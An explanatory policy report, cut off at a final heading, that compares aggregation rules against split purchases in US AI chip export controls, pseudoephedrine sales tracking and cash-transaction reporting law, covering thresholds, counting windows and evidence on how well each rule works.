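# Aggregation Rules Against Split Purchases, Applied to AI Chip Buyers

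## What is a split purchase, and what does an aggregation rule count?

A split purchase is one purchase that the buyer has divided into several smaller ones so that each stays under a legal limit. Suppose a rule requires a license for any order of 300 or more units, and a buyer wants 1,000. A single order would need a license, but four orders of 250 would not if each is counted separately. To prevent this, an aggregation rule counts several transactions as one when applying the limit.

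US law uses aggregation rules against people who buy cold medicine to make methamphetamine, and against people who keep cash deposits small so that the bank will not report them. Split purchases are also a problem for export controls on AI chips wherever those controls depend on how many chips a customer gets.

The threshold is the quantity or value at which a limit, reporting requirement or license requirement begins, here 300 units. Splitting means dividing a purchase so that each part stays under the threshold. One firm can do this alone by placing all four orders itself. Smurfing is splitting that uses several recruits or identities to buy or deposit for one principal. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes how meth cooks recruited groups of people to buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant and a key ingredient of the drug, at multiple stores,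 with each recruit buying only the legal amount.

Structuring is a legal term for arranging cash transactions to evade a reporting requirement. The definition in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual from the council of federal bank regulators, covers cash in any amount, at one bank or several, on one day or many, if the purpose is to evade the report that banks file on cash over $10,000. An aggregation rule adds up transactions regardless of purpose. The cash rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, adds up one business day at a time, so a shopkeeper who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report even with no intent to evade it. Someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday doesn't trigger one, but may still be structuring. FFIEC advises banks to look at the account's history before concluding that.

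### AI chips and how US rules measure them

AI chips are processors that can do many calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them for graphics and games, and they proved good at other highly parallel work too, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts. Buyers rarely want just one chip for serious AI work. They network chips into clusters to reach whatever total performance they need. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, cites this as a reason not to judge exports chip by chip.

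The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives national security and foreign policy as the reasons. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power behind frontier AI models, which have both military and civilian uses.

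Several companies handle a chip before it reaches a user. A company such as NVIDIA designs it, a foundry fabricates it, and sometimes another company packages it. Server makers then build the chips into machines. NVIDIA, for example, lists its H200 chip for partner servers with four or eight GPUs. Distributors and resellers may then sell those servers to the final user. So the company that takes an order is often not the chip's designer, and if a customer buys from two server makers, those competitors have little reason to compare orders.

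BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, so the formula includes a 2 to match. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or of the larger one if they differ. The exporter adds up the results for all processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest total counts.

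The datasheet for the H200 SXM, NVIDIA (2023), lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second. A footnote marks that figure "With sparsity", meaning that it relies on the chip skipping zeros in the data. BIS requires the speed without that shortcut, which is half as large, or 1,979. The datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it only remains to multiply by the bit length, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit result is the same, because the speed halves and the bit length doubles. The 64-bit result is only 67 × 64 = 4,288, so it isn't used. Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and wrongly place the H200 above the 21,000 line, below which BIS has been willing since January 2026 to consider exports to China case by case.

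The basic control starts at a TPP of 4,800 per chip, or lower for some chips, so a buyer can't avoid it by ordering fewer. Where a destination requires a license for the H200, an order for one chip needs a license just as an order for 1,000 does. Splitting a purchase helps a buyer only where a rule counts a total, as one part of the November 2026 rule does. That part applies to data centers that give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that this total can add up across linked sites.

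### The four choices

In this example, the 1,000 units are H200s and the threshold is still the invented 300 chips. A rule that treats several orders as one must specify who counts as one buyer, the period over which orders are added together (the counting window), which sellers' orders are included, and the unit of measurement. The table applies each choice to the purchase.

| How the buyer gets 1,000 chips | Count that misses it | Count that catches it |
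|---|---|---|
| Four orders of 250 from one firm, 31 days apart | Per 30 days: 250 | Per rolling 12 months: 1,000 |
| 250 each through four shell firms with one owner | Per company: 250 | Per beneficial owner: 1,000 |
| 250 each through four independent traders | Per beneficial owner: 250 | Per person they buy for: 1,000 |
| 250 from each of four sellers | Per seller: 250 | Across all sellers: 1,000 |
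| One order for 125 servers with eight chips each | In servers: 125 | In chips: 1,000 |

The cash rule specifies all four choices. It adds up transactions "by or on behalf of any person" during one business day, across all the domestic branches of one bank, in dollars of cash. It applies only if the bank knows that the transactions belong together.

A seller may not know enough to tell which firms count as one buyer. A shell firm is a company with little or no business of its own, which holds assets or makes purchases for someone else. Its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if its papers name someone else. A rule that counts by beneficial owner will treat four shell firms with the same owner as one buyer if the seller can find out who is behind them. The four traders in the table are a harder case because they share only a customer, not an owner. A rule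 with words like "on behalf of" covers them, but to apply it the seller would have to learn of a private arrangement that appears in no company register.

The counting window determines how quickly a buyer can accumulate chips while staying under the threshold. A buyer who may take 299 chips every 30 days can take nearly 3,600 a year and reach 1,000 in about three months. With a one-day window, reaching 1,000 takes four days. A calendar-year window is far stricter, but it still lets a buyer take 299 chips on December 31 and another 299 on January 1. A rolling twelve-month window would count those orders together as 598. Even with orders timed this way, a buyer under the calendar-year rule needs orders in four different calendar years to reach 1,000, so the purchases must span at least two years.

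How much the wait matters depends on how fast the goods lose their value. IFP estimates that past generations of AI chips stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. A three-month wait is a small part of that, and a two-year wait is half. Longer windows also require sellers to keep and search more records. OTS, a former US regulator of savings institutions, told those institutions in a since-rescinded bulletin that they needed no separate system to track cash adding up over more than one business day.

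Counting across sellers requires either a record that the sellers share or an authority that sees every sale. Even a ten-year counting window would not reveal a split purchase to a seller that sees only the 250 chips it sold. Pharmacies have gone furthest in counting across sellers. GAO reports that electronic systems linking stores' logbooks can block a person who tries to buy more than the law allows, even if the earlier purchases were at other stores. Smurfing limited the effect, because each recruit could stay within the individual limit and the systems did not add different people's purchases together.

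The unit a rule counts can determine whether a buyer reaches the threshold. In the last row of the table, a buyer stays under it without splitting the purchase because the rule counts boxes. Counting chips fixes that but treats unequal chips as equal. IFP puts the H20, a weaker NVIDIA chip made to comply with earlier export thresholds, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H200 at 1,979 trillion. A buyer who stays just under the threshold with 299 H200s therefore gets as much 8-bit computing power as about 2,000 H20s.

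A threshold in TPP accounts for differences in packaging, because 1,000 H200s come to 15,832,000 TPP however the seller packs them. As of August 2026, BIS already required license applicants to state the total aggregated TPP of each item they wanted to export, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

TPP is still a rough measure for comparing chip generations. According to IFP, NVIDIA's newer GB300 performs 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 5,000 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying each speed, in trillions, by its bit length gives a TPP of 60,000 or 40,000, and the rule uses the higher figure. One GB300 therefore counts as 3.8 H200s, but it does the work of about 2.5 H200s at 8 bits, which IFP described in December 2025 as the leading format for training. A buyer of GB300s would use up a TPP allowance faster than the chips' practical value warrants, at least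 until developers make full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

Buyers can also combine methods, and then widening only one setting does little. Suppose each of the four shell firms buys from a different seller. A rule that groups purchases by beneficial owner but counts each seller separately produces four totals of 250. So does a rule that covers all sellers but treats each company as a separate buyer. Only a rule that groups purchases by owner across all sellers produces a total of 1,000. But a rule with every setting wide also adds up unrelated purchases, such as 200 chips for each of two subsidiaries that run separate businesses under one parent.

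A rule can avoid the question of who the buyer is by capping total shipments to a destination. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes case-by-case review for China depend on, among other things, a certification that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. Dividing an order among Chinese firms does not evade this cap, because shipments to all of them count toward the same total. However, the cap does not limit how much any one firm may receive.

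### Splitting and false end-user statements

A buyer who splits an order may tell the truth on every form. For example, a firm could place four orders of 250 chips in its own name and have them delivered to its real address. Another firm could order all 1,000 chips at once, name a data center in Malaysia as the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives an exported item), and then send the chips on to China. An aggregation rule deals only with the first firm, because the seller already has the right count for the second, and adding up orders would not reveal the false destination.

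Cash reporting law also treats the two separately, and a person can do either without the other. One paragraph of eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* prohibits causing a bank to file a report that contains a material misstatement, and the next prohibits structuring.

A false statement can be worth more to an AI chip buyer than any amount of splitting. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a law firm's note on BIS guidance of May 2026, explains that exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere. BIS first imposed that requirement in 2023. A foreign subsidiary that conceals its Chinese parent therefore gains from the lie on its first chip, since no threshold is involved. The remedy is to investigate customers, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced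 Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership as part of complying with its new data-center control.

Shell firms make the distinction harder to see, because the same company can serve both purposes. A buyer can use four shells to look like four separate customers, and even one shell can hide that the buyer is Chinese. Ownership records help with either problem, but a seller needs less information to detect a split purchase. If four new customers give the same delivery address and pay from the same bank account, the seller has good grounds to add their orders together without knowing who owns them. To find out whether the chips are going to China, the seller has to know who the customer is and where the chips end up, even when there is only one order.

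## How do pharmacy logbooks add up one buyer's purchases, and did this stop smurfing?

US law limits how much pseudoephedrine, the methamphetamine ingredient found in cold medicines such as Sudafed, one person may buy without a prescription.

Until 2006 the federal threshold applied to each transaction separately. A shop that sold a customer more than 9 grams at once had to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and keep records, although blister packs were mostly exempt. According to DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), most shops stayed under the threshold to avoid the paperwork, so it worked much like a sales limit. Customers could still get more than the threshold amount by splitting it across two purchases.

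The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, which became law in March 2006, limits a customer's combined purchases. A shop may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams in a calendar day across all transactions, and a customer may buy no more than 9 grams in any 30 days across all shops. Both limits count grams of the drug itself, so a buyer can't get more of it by choosing a different pack size or strength. DEA calculated that 3.6 grams is 146 of the common 30 mg tablets or 73 of the 60 mg tablets, and that 9 grams is 366 of the 30 mg tablets or 183 of the 60 mg tablets.

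The 30-day limit covers a rolling window, but the daily limit resets at midnight, so a customer at an all-night pharmacy could buy 3.6 grams at 11:50 p.m. and another 3.6 grams at 12:10 a.m.

Under the federal rules, an ordinary shop must obey only the daily limit. U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* makes it a crime for the customer to "knowingly or intentionally" buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. A first conviction carries up to a year in prison, a fine of at least $1,000, or both. A clerk therefore has to add up only what a customer buys at that shop in one day, and only the customer knows the month's total. Some states require more of the shop. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0271*, for example, forbids a pharmacy to knowingly sell one person more than 7.5 grams in 30 days.

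Purchase limits can be enforced only if the shop records who bought what. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) requires the customer to show a photo ID and sign a logbook that lists their name and address, the date and time, the product and the quantity. The shop must check that the name matches the ID and keep each entry for at least two years. The only exemption is for a single package with no more than 60 mg. A customer who lies in the logbook risks up to five years in prison, far more than for a first purchase over the limit.

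When kept on paper, these records could not stop a buyer from going from shop to shop. Suppose a customer buys 3.6 grams at each of three pharmacies on a Monday. The total is 10.8 grams, so the customer has committed an offense, but each clerk sees only one lawful sale and none of the pharmacies has broken the law. The evidence is in three separate logbooks because federal rules require each seller to keep its log at the place of sale or at its own central office. GAO notes that police had to go from retailer to retailer to read or copy the logs. They could therefore find the excess only after the customer had the pills.

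According to North Carolina Health News' *Portable Meth Lab* (2012), North Carolina had its own 30-day limit from 2006, but shops there relied on paper for almost six years, until they started to track sales electronically in January 2012.

### A sale in the National Precursor Log Exchange

The system that North Carolina joined is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared database of pseudoephedrine sales. It is a stop-sale system, meaning that it blocks a purchase that would take the buyer over the limit. A sale goes like this:

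1. The customer asks for a box and shows a photo ID. The clerk scans the ID or types in the details, using either the shop's own till software or a web page.
2. NPLEx looks up earlier purchases under that identity at every connected shop, including shops in other NPLEx states.
3. It adds the new box to the totals for the day and for the past 30 days. If the customer has already bought 7.2 grams this month and wants a box with 2.4 grams, the new total would be 9.6 grams.
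4. Because 9.6 is more than 9, the clerk gets an alert to stop the sale. The clerk would also get one if the customer was too young or, where the law bars such buyers, had a conviction for making methamphetamine. Clerks can generally override the alert in special circumstances, such as a threat of violence.
5. If the total is within the limits, the sale goes through and the purchase counts toward the customer's next check.

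If the connection fails, Michigan Legislature's *2025 HIB 4947* (2025), a bill on the state's tracking law, requires the shop to keep a written log until the system works again. During an outage, the shop can therefore see only its own sales.

Unlike the federal rule for shops, NPLEx also checks the daily limit across sellers, so the three-pharmacy customer could buy only the first 3.6 grams on Monday. Equifax's *NPLEx* quotes an Iowa pharmacist who says the pharmacy no longer has to worry about what a customer bought elsewhere that day.

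Police can search the same records online and set up alerts for a named person. GAO describes a Tennessee drug task force that did this for someone it already suspected. The task force got an email when the suspect bought pseudoephedrine, and its investigation found that the suspect had sold the drug to a methamphetamine cook in Mississippi. Finding an unknown buyer who uses several identities is much harder, and depends on how well investigators can link those identities.

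The National Association of Drug Diversion Investigators (NADDI), a professional association, runs NPLEx, and the drug's manufacturers pay for it. According to NADDI's *National Precursor Log Exchange*, once a state passes a tracking law, its agencies, pharmacies and police use the system free of charge. Appriss, a Kentucky company, developed the software, which Equifax now provides.

The manufacturers had a commercial reason to pay for electronic tracking, which keeps the medicine on sale to anyone with an ID. The main alternative was to require a prescription, as Mississippi did in 2010. GAO found that the state's sales of pseudoephedrine products, not counting Walmart's, fell from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011.

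Manufacturers' payments were voluntary at first, and in 2013 GAO warned that they might not last. States have since begun to require them. Mississippi, which went back to over-the-counter sales and adopted NPLEx in 2021, passed the first law requiring every manufacturer to contribute, according to the manufacturers' trade association, CHPA (2025). The chain drugstores' association, NACDS (2025), warned shops that from October 2025 NPLEx would stop processing products in Mississippi from non-participating companies. Illinois has charged manufacturers monthly fees since that month.

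### What the blocked sales show

NPLEx blocks a lot of sales. GAO obtained these counts from Appriss:

| | 2011 | January–July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| States using NPLEx | 11 | 17 |
| Purchases | 15,479,147 | 18,729,125 |
| Grams bought | 31,089,533 | 38,741,225 |
| Blocked attempts | 435,406 | 500,031 |
| Grams blocked | 1,142,032 | 1,412,451 |

That is about one blocked attempt for every 36 purchases in 2011 and one for every 37 in 2012. The system has grown since then. CHPA reports that 38 states now require it, and that in 2024 it blocked sales of nearly 2 million boxes containing more than 5 million grams of the drug. Equifax's *Methcheck* reports that the system covers 90% of US transactions and connects more than 42,000 shops.

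The blocked grams are not a reliable measure of how much pseudoephedrine was kept from potential criminals, although CHPA presents them that way. If five shops refuse a customer who wants one box, that counts as five blocks. A blocked customer may be able to buy the box a few days later, when an older purchase drops out of the 30-day window, or may send someone else to buy it the same day. Some blocked customers only want the drug for bad allergies.

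Careful smurfing produces no blocked sales, so the number of blocked sales could fall because fewer people are trying to buy too much or because those who try have become better organized.

Recruiting buyers costs little compared with what the pills are worth. According to GAO, a box that costs $7 or less can sell for $30 to $100. The average box in 2011 held just under 2 grams, so one person can buy four and stay within the monthly limit. Those four boxes bring in roughly $90 to $370 more than they cost, which the recruit and the organizer share. Recruits have included students, elderly people and homeless people. Some organizers worked on a large scale and sold to brokers, who often resold the pills to Mexican trafficking organizations with very large labs in California.

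### The Tennessee ring

In 2012 a routine traffic stop led police in Tennessee to a smurfing ring. According to GAO, at least eight people had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine. The tracking system blocked one purchase, of 2.4 grams.

The ring's 70 false IDs added surprisingly little to the amount of pseudoephedrine it got. Eight people who each bought 9 grams a month under their own names would have had 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 grams after nine months without going over the limit, and the ring got about 16 grams more. A perfect ID check would have forced the members to use their real names, but they could still have bought almost as much.

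The ring may have used each false ID once, up to the monthly limit, and then dropped it. Divided among 70 IDs, 664 grams comes to about 9.5 grams each, close to the monthly limit of 9 grams. Seventy-four IDs at 9 grams each would give 666 grams. If the ring had used all 70 IDs every month, it could have bought 5,670 grams.

If that is right, the group used false IDs mainly to avoid notice. Someone who buys the maximum nine months in a row stands out in the records, and police can put a watch on the name, whereas a name that appears for only one month is much harder to notice. There may be other reasons, such as some members having convictions that barred them from buying. GAO gives only the totals, not the purchases under each ID, so its account isn't enough to settle the question.

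False IDs also weaken the records as evidence. An advisory board of police and prosecutors told GAO that false IDs had corrupted the tracking databases so badly that prosecutors preferred to have eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges. Gathering that evidence makes each case slow and expensive, which is a problem when the defendants are a group of people who each bought a few boxes.

Of the four choices involved in designing an aggregation rule, NPLEx is weak only on who counts as one buyer. Each new recruit or false ID gives a smurfing group another 9-gram allowance.

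### Lab numbers in the tracking states

GAO's 2013 study provides the broadest evidence on whether tracking worked. It used DEA's national database of lab incidents, which include seizures of labs, dumpsites, chemicals and glassware. GAO examined lab incident counts from 2002 to 2011 in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest.

| Lab incidents | 2004 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
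|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (tracking since June 2008) | 622 | 310 | 442 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma (since 2006) | 914 | 114 | 194 | 784 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (since 2006) | 2,369 | 603 | 834 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |

Meth lab incidents in Kentucky roughly quadrupled in the three years after tracking began. In Oklahoma and Tennessee, they fell at first and then rose steeply. GAO concluded that tracking helped enforce individual purchase limits but had not reduced lab incidents, partly because of smurfing.

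This is good evidence that tracking wasn't enough to reduce the number of incidents, but much weaker evidence that it did nothing, because the study doesn't estimate what would have happened without it. Incidents nationwide rose from about 7,000 in 2007 to more than 15,000 in 2010. They rose faster in these three states, but the increase was generally worst in the South and Midwest, and states with a growing problem may have been the first to adopt tracking. GAO ran a statistical model for Oregon's prescription law, discussed below, but not for tracking. It also interviewed officials in four states with tracking, but cautions that their views don't necessarily hold elsewhere.

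The incident counts also have problems. Police had to report a lab to DEA only if they used DEA money to clean it up, and that money ran out in February 2011 and didn't return until October. The 2011 figures are therefore probably too low, which would make the true rise steeper. Tracking can also raise the count by helping police find labs, so a state can look worse in the table even if its number of labs hasn't changed.

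The increase in Tennessee's row of the table happened while the state was recording sales but not blocking them. Until the end of 2011, its lead-generating system let purchases over the limit go ahead and showed the excess to investigators. Tennessee moved to NPLEx in January 2012.

For the period after the switch, Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* (2014) reports 1,811 lab seizures in 2012 and 1,485 in the first ten months of 2013. The monthly average went from 151 to 149, so the second year of blocking brought almost no further improvement. The 2012 figure is 22% below the 2,326 incidents in DEA's data for 2011, but the two sources may not count the same things. Summarizing his office's study, state comptroller Justin P. Wilson said that incidents had not decreased substantially under NPLEx, and police blamed smurfing.

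### The one-pot method and supply from Mexico

Smurfing changed after 2007, and so did the way people made methamphetamine. The new "one-pot" method, which began to spread that year, needs less pseudoephedrine than older methods and no equipment beyond a plastic bottle. It also yields less, so it suits people who make the drug for themselves.

That alone would raise the number of labs, even if buyers found no new way around the limits. The same amount of pseudoephedrine can supply one large lab or many small ones, and the table counts each lab as an incident. From 2008 to 2011, more than 87% of the seized labs whose capacity police recorded could make less than 2 ounces. Someone cooking small batches also needs few helpers, perhaps none, to buy enough pseudoephedrine within the legal limit.

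The officials GAO consulted named both smurfing and the one-pot method as main causes of the increase. Nobody in the study tried to measure how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require figures on how much pseudoephedrine reached labs, which the incident data don't include.

The electronic systems don't deserve credit for the earlier fall either, because most states didn't have them yet. National incidents dropped from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, after states and then Congress put the medicine behind the counter and limited its sale. *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?* estimated, from differences in when states passed their laws, that the restrictions cut the number of labs in a state by 36%. That is a substantial effect, but only about half the national drop in percentage terms. The study found no change in how much methamphetamine people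 used, which suggests that they got it elsewhere.

In 2013, GAO reported a DEA estimate that Mexican trafficking organizations made about 80% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed. GAO's *Illicit Synthetic Drugs* (2025) calls these organizations a major supplier and reports that they buy their ingredients mainly from China and produce the drug in Mexico. US pharmacy logs do not cover those purchases. If small US labs have become rarer since 2013, cheap imports may be the reason, so a decline would not by itself show that NPLEx had started to work. If the main goal is to reduce drug use rather than lab fires, even a perfect count of pharmacy purchases would have addressed only a small part of the supply.

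### Western Australia

A study from Western Australia comes closer to testing the tracking itself. Pharmacies there use a real-time system called ProjectSTOP. The pharmacist enters the customer's ID, sees whether that person has recently bought pseudoephedrine elsewhere, and decides whether to sell. Pharmacies could join from 2007, and the state made the system compulsory in November 2010.

*Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 2,573,905 requests at 572 pharmacies between December 2007 and February 2014. The study adjusted for season and population growth, then tested whether the numbers jumped when recording became compulsory and whether the yearly trend changed.

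Refusals per pharmacy were growing by 14% a year before November 2010. They jumped 17% around that time, perhaps because people who had been using unconnected pharmacies now met a check there too, and then fell by 20% a year. Total requests did not jump. They had been declining slightly, which could have been chance, and afterward they fell by 7% a year.

Hattingh and colleagues read this as a sign that ProjectSTOP succeeded in addressing suspicious sales. Refusals would fall if buyers for illegal labs gave up, but they would also fall if those buyers started to send people with clean records, because a smurf's request appears in this data as an ordinary sale. The study had no comparison state and didn't look at labs or the supply of methamphetamine.

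The drop in total requests is more encouraging, since smurfing alone would not reduce them. The drop is too large to come from the refused customers, who made only 0.9% of requests. Perhaps many illegal buyers stayed away because they expected a check. But legitimate customers may also have bought less, and the statistical evidence that the trend changed at all is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

The data also suggest a risk in leaving the decision to counter staff, who may hand over the medicine if they fear for their safety. Staff marked 2.2% of requests as these "safety sales", more than twice the share they refused.

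### Removing the allowance

Oregon, from 2006, and Mississippi, from 2010, instead required a prescription for every purchase. Smurfing depends on any adult being able to buy some amount on request, which this rule prevents. An organizer who recruits ten more people gets nothing from them unless they obtain prescriptions.

Lab incidents fell in both states. In Mississippi they dropped by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. In GAO's model, Oregon's law was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of incidents, after adjusting for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico. But 2012 studies by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma had not found such an effect, and GAO attributes the difference to methods and to when each team obtained its data. States next to Oregon had no prescription law, yet their incidents also fell by 76% to 94% between 2005 and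 2011. Even so, the contrast with the tracking states is notable, especially in Missouri, where the two approaches existed side by side. Incidents there rose by nearly 7% statewide from 2010 to 2011, but fell by almost half in the southeastern area, which had most of the towns and counties with prescription rules.

Buyers responded by crossing state lines. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighboring states by people with Mississippi IDs. Some of these purchases were surely for colds, but Mississippi police believed that much of the medicine went to labs. The neighboring states could see the purchases in their records, but the system did not block customers who stayed within the limit. Arkansas and Alabama therefore changed their laws. Since 2011 Arkansas has required a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or military ID, and in 2012 Alabama began to require one from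 residents of states that have a prescription rule.

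## How does cash-reporting law deal with deposits kept under the threshold?

US law requires a bank that handles more than $10,000 in cash for a customer to send the government a currency transaction report. The law doesn't limit how much cash a person may deposit, so the deposit goes through with or without a report. The reports give investigators leads, whereas NPLEx stops the sale.

A customer who wants to avoid the report has to keep each deposit at $10,000 or less. The law counters this with an aggregation rule that binds the bank and a ban on structuring that binds the customer.

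### The report and its threshold

According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a bank must check the ID of the person at the counter and record their name and address. If that person is acting for someone else, such as an employer, the bank must also record that party's identity, along with any account and taxpayer numbers. The bank has 15 days to file the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department bureau, and must keep a copy for five years. The requirement covers cash deposits, withdrawals, currency exchanges and loan payments. Banks may exempt some customers, including government agencies and companies listed on the major stock exchanges.

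The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. FinCEN officials could find no record of why the Treasury chose $10,000, though the figure may have come from a 1945 rule. Banks and other institutions filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002, and inflation may explain part of the increase.

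The threshold did not change in 2025 and was still $10,000 in September 2026. The regulations on eCFR, current to August 13, 2026, list that figure, and FinCEN told businesses in a September 2 order to keep filing reports on amounts above it.

Pressure to raise the threshold has grown, however. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) quotes FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, as saying in July that the Treasury's top leadership was discussing the thresholds. In September, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering raising them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from January, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and update it every five years. By GAO's counts, about 79% of the reports filed from 2014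 to 2023 were for $30,000 or less, so the bill would eliminate most such reports.

FinCEN has lowered the threshold for some businesses near the Mexican border. An order from March 2025 required money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions of $200 or more (FinCEN, 2025). The latest version, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets the threshold at $1,000 and covers listed ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027.

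Businesses sued over the cost, and courts in both original states blocked the government from enforcing the order against some of them. A federal appeals court upheld the California injunction two to one. The Identity Project, an advocacy group, reports in *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026) that the majority found FinCEN had skipped the required public comment and failed to consider the effect on businesses.

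### What the bank has to add up

The Treasury added the aggregation rule in 1987, 15 years after it introduced the report, to deal with customers who were splitting their transactions.

The rule covers both the person who brings the cash and the person it is for, so a bank must total the deposits for each. Suppose a bookkeeper deposits $6,000 for a bakery and $5,000 for a florist at the same bank on the same day. Neither shop has reached the threshold, but the bank must file a report if it knows that one person brought in the combined $11,000. It must also file a report if it knows that two employees each deposited $6,000 for the bakery that day, because the combined $12,000 was for one business.

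Cash in and cash out count separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 in a day has moved $11,000, but neither total is over $10,000.

Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day. If a shopkeeper puts $4,000 into the night deposit box on Friday evening and again on Saturday and Sunday, the bank has to treat this as $12,000 received on Monday.

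The rule depends on what the bank knows, and banks disagree about how much they have to find out. Among the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed, some identified everyone who brought in cash, some started at $500 or another low amount, and three large banks did not collect this information for transactions below $10,000. A bank that identifies everyone will see the bookkeeper's name on both deposits, but one that asks only above $10,000 may never learn that the same person made them, in which case it has no duty to combine them.

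A bank can more easily add up deposits to one account, because it doesn't need to know who brought the cash. FinCEN lets the bank tick a box instead of naming the depositors if it identified none of them, each transaction was below the threshold, and at least one took place at a teller's window. Adding up deposits across accounts requires more judgment. For example, FinCEN presumes in its guidance that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner.

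Aggregation can also make reports harder to use. One large bank told GAO it had seen reports with more than 750 parties, and some investigators said large reports can combine unrelated transactions and obscure where the money went. Even so, an estimated 68% of law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports thought removing the aggregation requirements would hurt their work. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

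### When the customer commits an offense

Whether a customer is guilty of structuring depends on the customer's purpose, not on whether any bank has a report to file.

Suppose someone sells a car for $27,000 in cash and on Monday deposits $9,000 at each of three unrelated banks. Each bank adds up the cash it received from this customer that day and gets $9,000, so it doesn't have to file a currency transaction report. Even if one bank learned of the other two deposits, it wouldn't have to count them, because the rule covers only its own branches.

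Splitting cash into deposits under the reporting threshold at several banks is a federal crime if the customer does it to keep the banks from reporting the cash. It is legal if the customer has another reason, such as a loan to repay at each bank.

The table shows what happens if the customer deposits the same $27,000 in other ways.

| How the $27,000 reaches the bank | Total to compare with $10,000 | Currency transaction report? |
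|---|---|---|
| One deposit at one bank | $27,000 | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of three branches of one bank on Monday | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank knows that the deposits are by or for one person |
| $9,000 from each of three friends, into the customer's account on Monday | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank knows that the deposits are for the customer |
| $9,000 at one bank on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | $9,000 each day | No |
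| $9,000 at each of three banks on Monday | $9,000 at each bank | No |

In every row except the first, a customer whose purpose was to evade the report is guilty of structuring, even if the bank files the report anyway.

The three friends are smurfs. The text of the offense on eCFR covers anyone who assists in structuring, so they are guilty too if they share the purpose of evading the report. A friend who thinks the deposit is an ordinary favor doesn't have that purpose. The cash rule is stricter here than the pharmacy limits, which give each recruit a separate allowance, because a recruit may not deposit any amount of cash to help someone evade the report.

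Under the border order, a customer can be guilty of structuring even when the business doesn't have to add the transactions together. The order applies to "each" transaction of $1,000 or more and has no aggregation rule of its own, so a customer who sends $900 twice in one day stays below the threshold. But FFIEC notes that the ban on structuring extends to reports required by such orders, so the customer may be guilty if they split the transaction to avoid a report.

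A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, even if the customer's deposits never total more than $10,000 in a day. Congress authorized the Treasury to require these reports in 1992. For most financial institutions, the duty starts when the transactions total $5,000, and a reason to suspect is enough. If the car seller deposits $9,000 a day for three days in a row, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report even though no currency transaction report is required.

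The three-bank case is harder to detect, because each bank sees only one $9,000 deposit, which isn't very suspicious in itself. Investigators could search FinCEN's database for the customer's name, but they would find only the deposits that a bank had considered suspicious enough to report.

### How investigators can show purpose

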